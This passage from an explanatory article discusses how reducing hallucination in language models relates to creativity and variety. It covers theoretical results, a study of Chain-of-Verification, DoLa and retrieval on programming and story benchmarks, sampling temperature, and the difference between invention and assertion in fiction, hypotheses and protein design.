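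The theory leaves out some of the errors that matter most for detection. It assumes that all of the training examples are true, and Kalavasis and colleagues do not count an error such as "The Earth is flat" as a hallucination if the model learned it from false training data. A model could therefore repeat a common misconception every time without contradicting any of the positive results.

No one needs a model that can produce every true sentence. A user who asks for the capital of France loses nothing if the model can't produce some other true sentence. But a generator with a density of one half could still leave out the one answer a user needs.

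The reason for the conflict is more relevant to trained models than the exact theorems are. True examples show what is valid but not where validity ends, so a generator that extends the pattern may produce falsehoods, and a cautious one may leave out valid outputs. Labelled falsehoods help to locate the boundary. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, with both true and false examples, a generator can combine full breadth with validity for every numbered list. Like Karbasi and colleagues' detector, this generator needs labels that eventually cover every falsehood.

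### Testing creativity after hallucination reduction

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether three methods for reducing hallucination also reduce variety. One was Dhuliawala and colleagues' Chain-of-Verification, in which the model questions its own draft. Another was retrieval, which added three passages from programming tutorials and similar documents to the prompt.

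The third method, DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers), changes how the model chooses each token. It compares the prediction of the network's final layer with that of an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen in between:

score of token x = log(probability at the final layer) − log(probability at the earlier layer)

Suppose an earlier layer gives one word a probability of 50% and another 10%, and the final layer gives them 50% and 40%. The first word's probability stays the same, while the second's quadruples. If all other words are too unlikely to qualify, DoLa gives the second word a probability of 80% and the first 20%. DoLa relies on the idea that factual knowledge tends to emerge in the later layers.

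Banerjee and colleagues distinguish convergent creativity, which means solving a problem correctly within its constraints, from divergent creativity, which means producing different or unusual ideas. They measured both on two benchmarks:

- NeoCoder has 199 programming problems and forbids up to five techniques for each. The convergent score is the share of programs that work and avoid the forbidden techniques. The divergent score is the average share of a program's techniques that appear in none of about 30 human solutions.
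- CS4 has 50 story prompts, each with 7 to 39 constraints. The convergent score multiplies coherence by the share of constraints that the story meets. The divergent score multiplies the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are distinct.

The programming test used Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Qwen-Coder 7B. The story test used the two smaller Llama models and Mistral. The table gives the approximate change in the divergent score relative to the same model without the method.

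| Method | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification | −3% to +12.5%, mostly gains | +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | −2.5% to +3%, mostly losses | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | not tested |

Convergent scores stayed close to the baseline and did not consistently rise or fall. Most of the divergent effects were also small. The largest gain and the largest loss both came from the 1-billion-parameter model. DoLa changed the two larger Llama models' programming scores by 1% or less. Banerjee and colleagues averaged three runs but report no significance tests, so some of these differences could be noise.

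The study also doesn't report how much each method reduced hallucination on these tasks, so it can't show whether a larger reduction in falsehood goes with a larger loss of creativity. But the three methods' different results do count against the idea that every method of reducing hallucination makes a model less inventive.

The two divergent scores measure unusualness more than useful invention. A program that doesn't work can earn a high score by using strange techniques, and a story made of random words would have almost no repeated sequences. The steady convergent scores suggest that quality did not fall sharply. But these scores don't measure the loss of facts, such as the correct names that Chain-of-Verification removed from lists. A method can make a model's programs and stories more varied while reducing the number of true facts it states.

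Banerjee and colleagues suggest that verification questions make the model consider more possibilities, but they did not test this separately. They attribute retrieval's weak effect to a poor match between the documents and the problems, which describe programming tasks through stories. In studying DoLa, they found that probes on the earlier layers were better at predicting unusual solutions. When they amplified the five layers most closely associated with such solutions and suppressed the five least associated, divergent scores rose and convergent scores did not fall. This supports their view that DoLa suppresses something useful for invention, and it suggests that the loss is avoidable.

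### Temperature and realism

Users can also change variety directly through the sampling temperature, T. If a token or answer originally has probability p, then

new probability ∝ p^(1/T)

A temperature below 1 favours likely answers, and one above 1 makes unlikely answers more common. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 90% of the time and each of ten wrong answers 1% of the time. In this example, lowering the temperature reduces both variety and falsehood. If the temperature formula is applied to whole answers, the model is right 99.9% of the time at T = 0.5 and 49% of the time at T = 2.

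Less falsehood doesn't necessarily mean less variety. If every date a model gives for Adam Kalai's birthday is wrong, lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution and only makes the model repeat one wrong date more often. A lower temperature removes errors only when the model already prefers the right answer. In a story, a higher temperature can produce a fresher plot or an incoherent sentence, but neither is necessarily a false claim.

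A related trade-off exists in image restoration, where a program reconstructs a clear picture from a blurred or damaged one. Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove that as restored images become more realistic, the smallest achievable uncertainty about the true image increases. Realism can also increase error. Suppose a pixel was originally either black (0) or white (1), with equal probability. Restoring it as grey (0.5) always gives a squared error of 0.25. Restoring it as black or white looks more realistic but is wrong half the time, so the average squared error is 0.5. An invented detail is harmless in the background of a video game, but it could mislead a doctor reading a restored scan of a patient.

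### Inventing without asserting

If nobody named Alexa Wilkins ate at Salumeria, that makes the sentence "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria" false in a report of what she did last Tuesday, but not in a short story, because the story's writer isn't claiming that it happened. Das and Srivastava's innovation theorems, which link new statements to false ones, assume that every new statement outside the set of facts is an error, so they don't apply to a story that readers know to be fiction.

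Similarly, a hypothesis such as "This compound may block the enzyme" proposes something to test, and it doesn't become a false report if the test fails. But the label "hypothesis" applies only to the proposal itself. If the model supports it with an invented experiment or a nonexistent article, those are still false claims about the world. A historical novel can also mislead readers who mistake an invented law or battle for historical fact.

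A generator could achieve complete breadth without asserting anything false by putting "this may be true" in front of every possible string. But a list of all 366 dates is useless to someone who needs a stranger's birthday and can't check it, because they would still have to work out which date is right.

Protein design shows how useful invention can be when good proposals can be separated from bad ones. A program proposes sequences of amino acids that may not exist in any known organism, and scientists make some of the proteins and test whether they fold or function as intended. Most proposals can fail without misleading anyone, as long as nobody presents them as working proteins before testing.

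In design work, a generator that fails more often can be the better one. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 candidates. One program produces small variations of a single design, and 20 of them work. Another produces 100 unrelated designs, and 5 of them work. The first program has the higher success rate, but the second gives the laboratory five different solutions rather than variations of one. Making the second program more cautious could reduce wasted tests but might also remove the most original successes.

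The tests are a reference because they supply information from outside the model, and their errors matter. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates work, and a test passes all 10 but also 5% of the other 990. About 50 useless candidates then pass, so only about one in six of the candidates that pass works. A second, independent test with the same error rate would leave only two or three useless candidates.

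Most of the trade-off between reducing falsehood and keeping variety disappears for fiction, because its inventions aren't presented as true. For hypotheses and designs, the trade-off is between variety and the resources needed for testing. The original trade-off remains for arbitrary facts that a user wants to rely on but cannot check.
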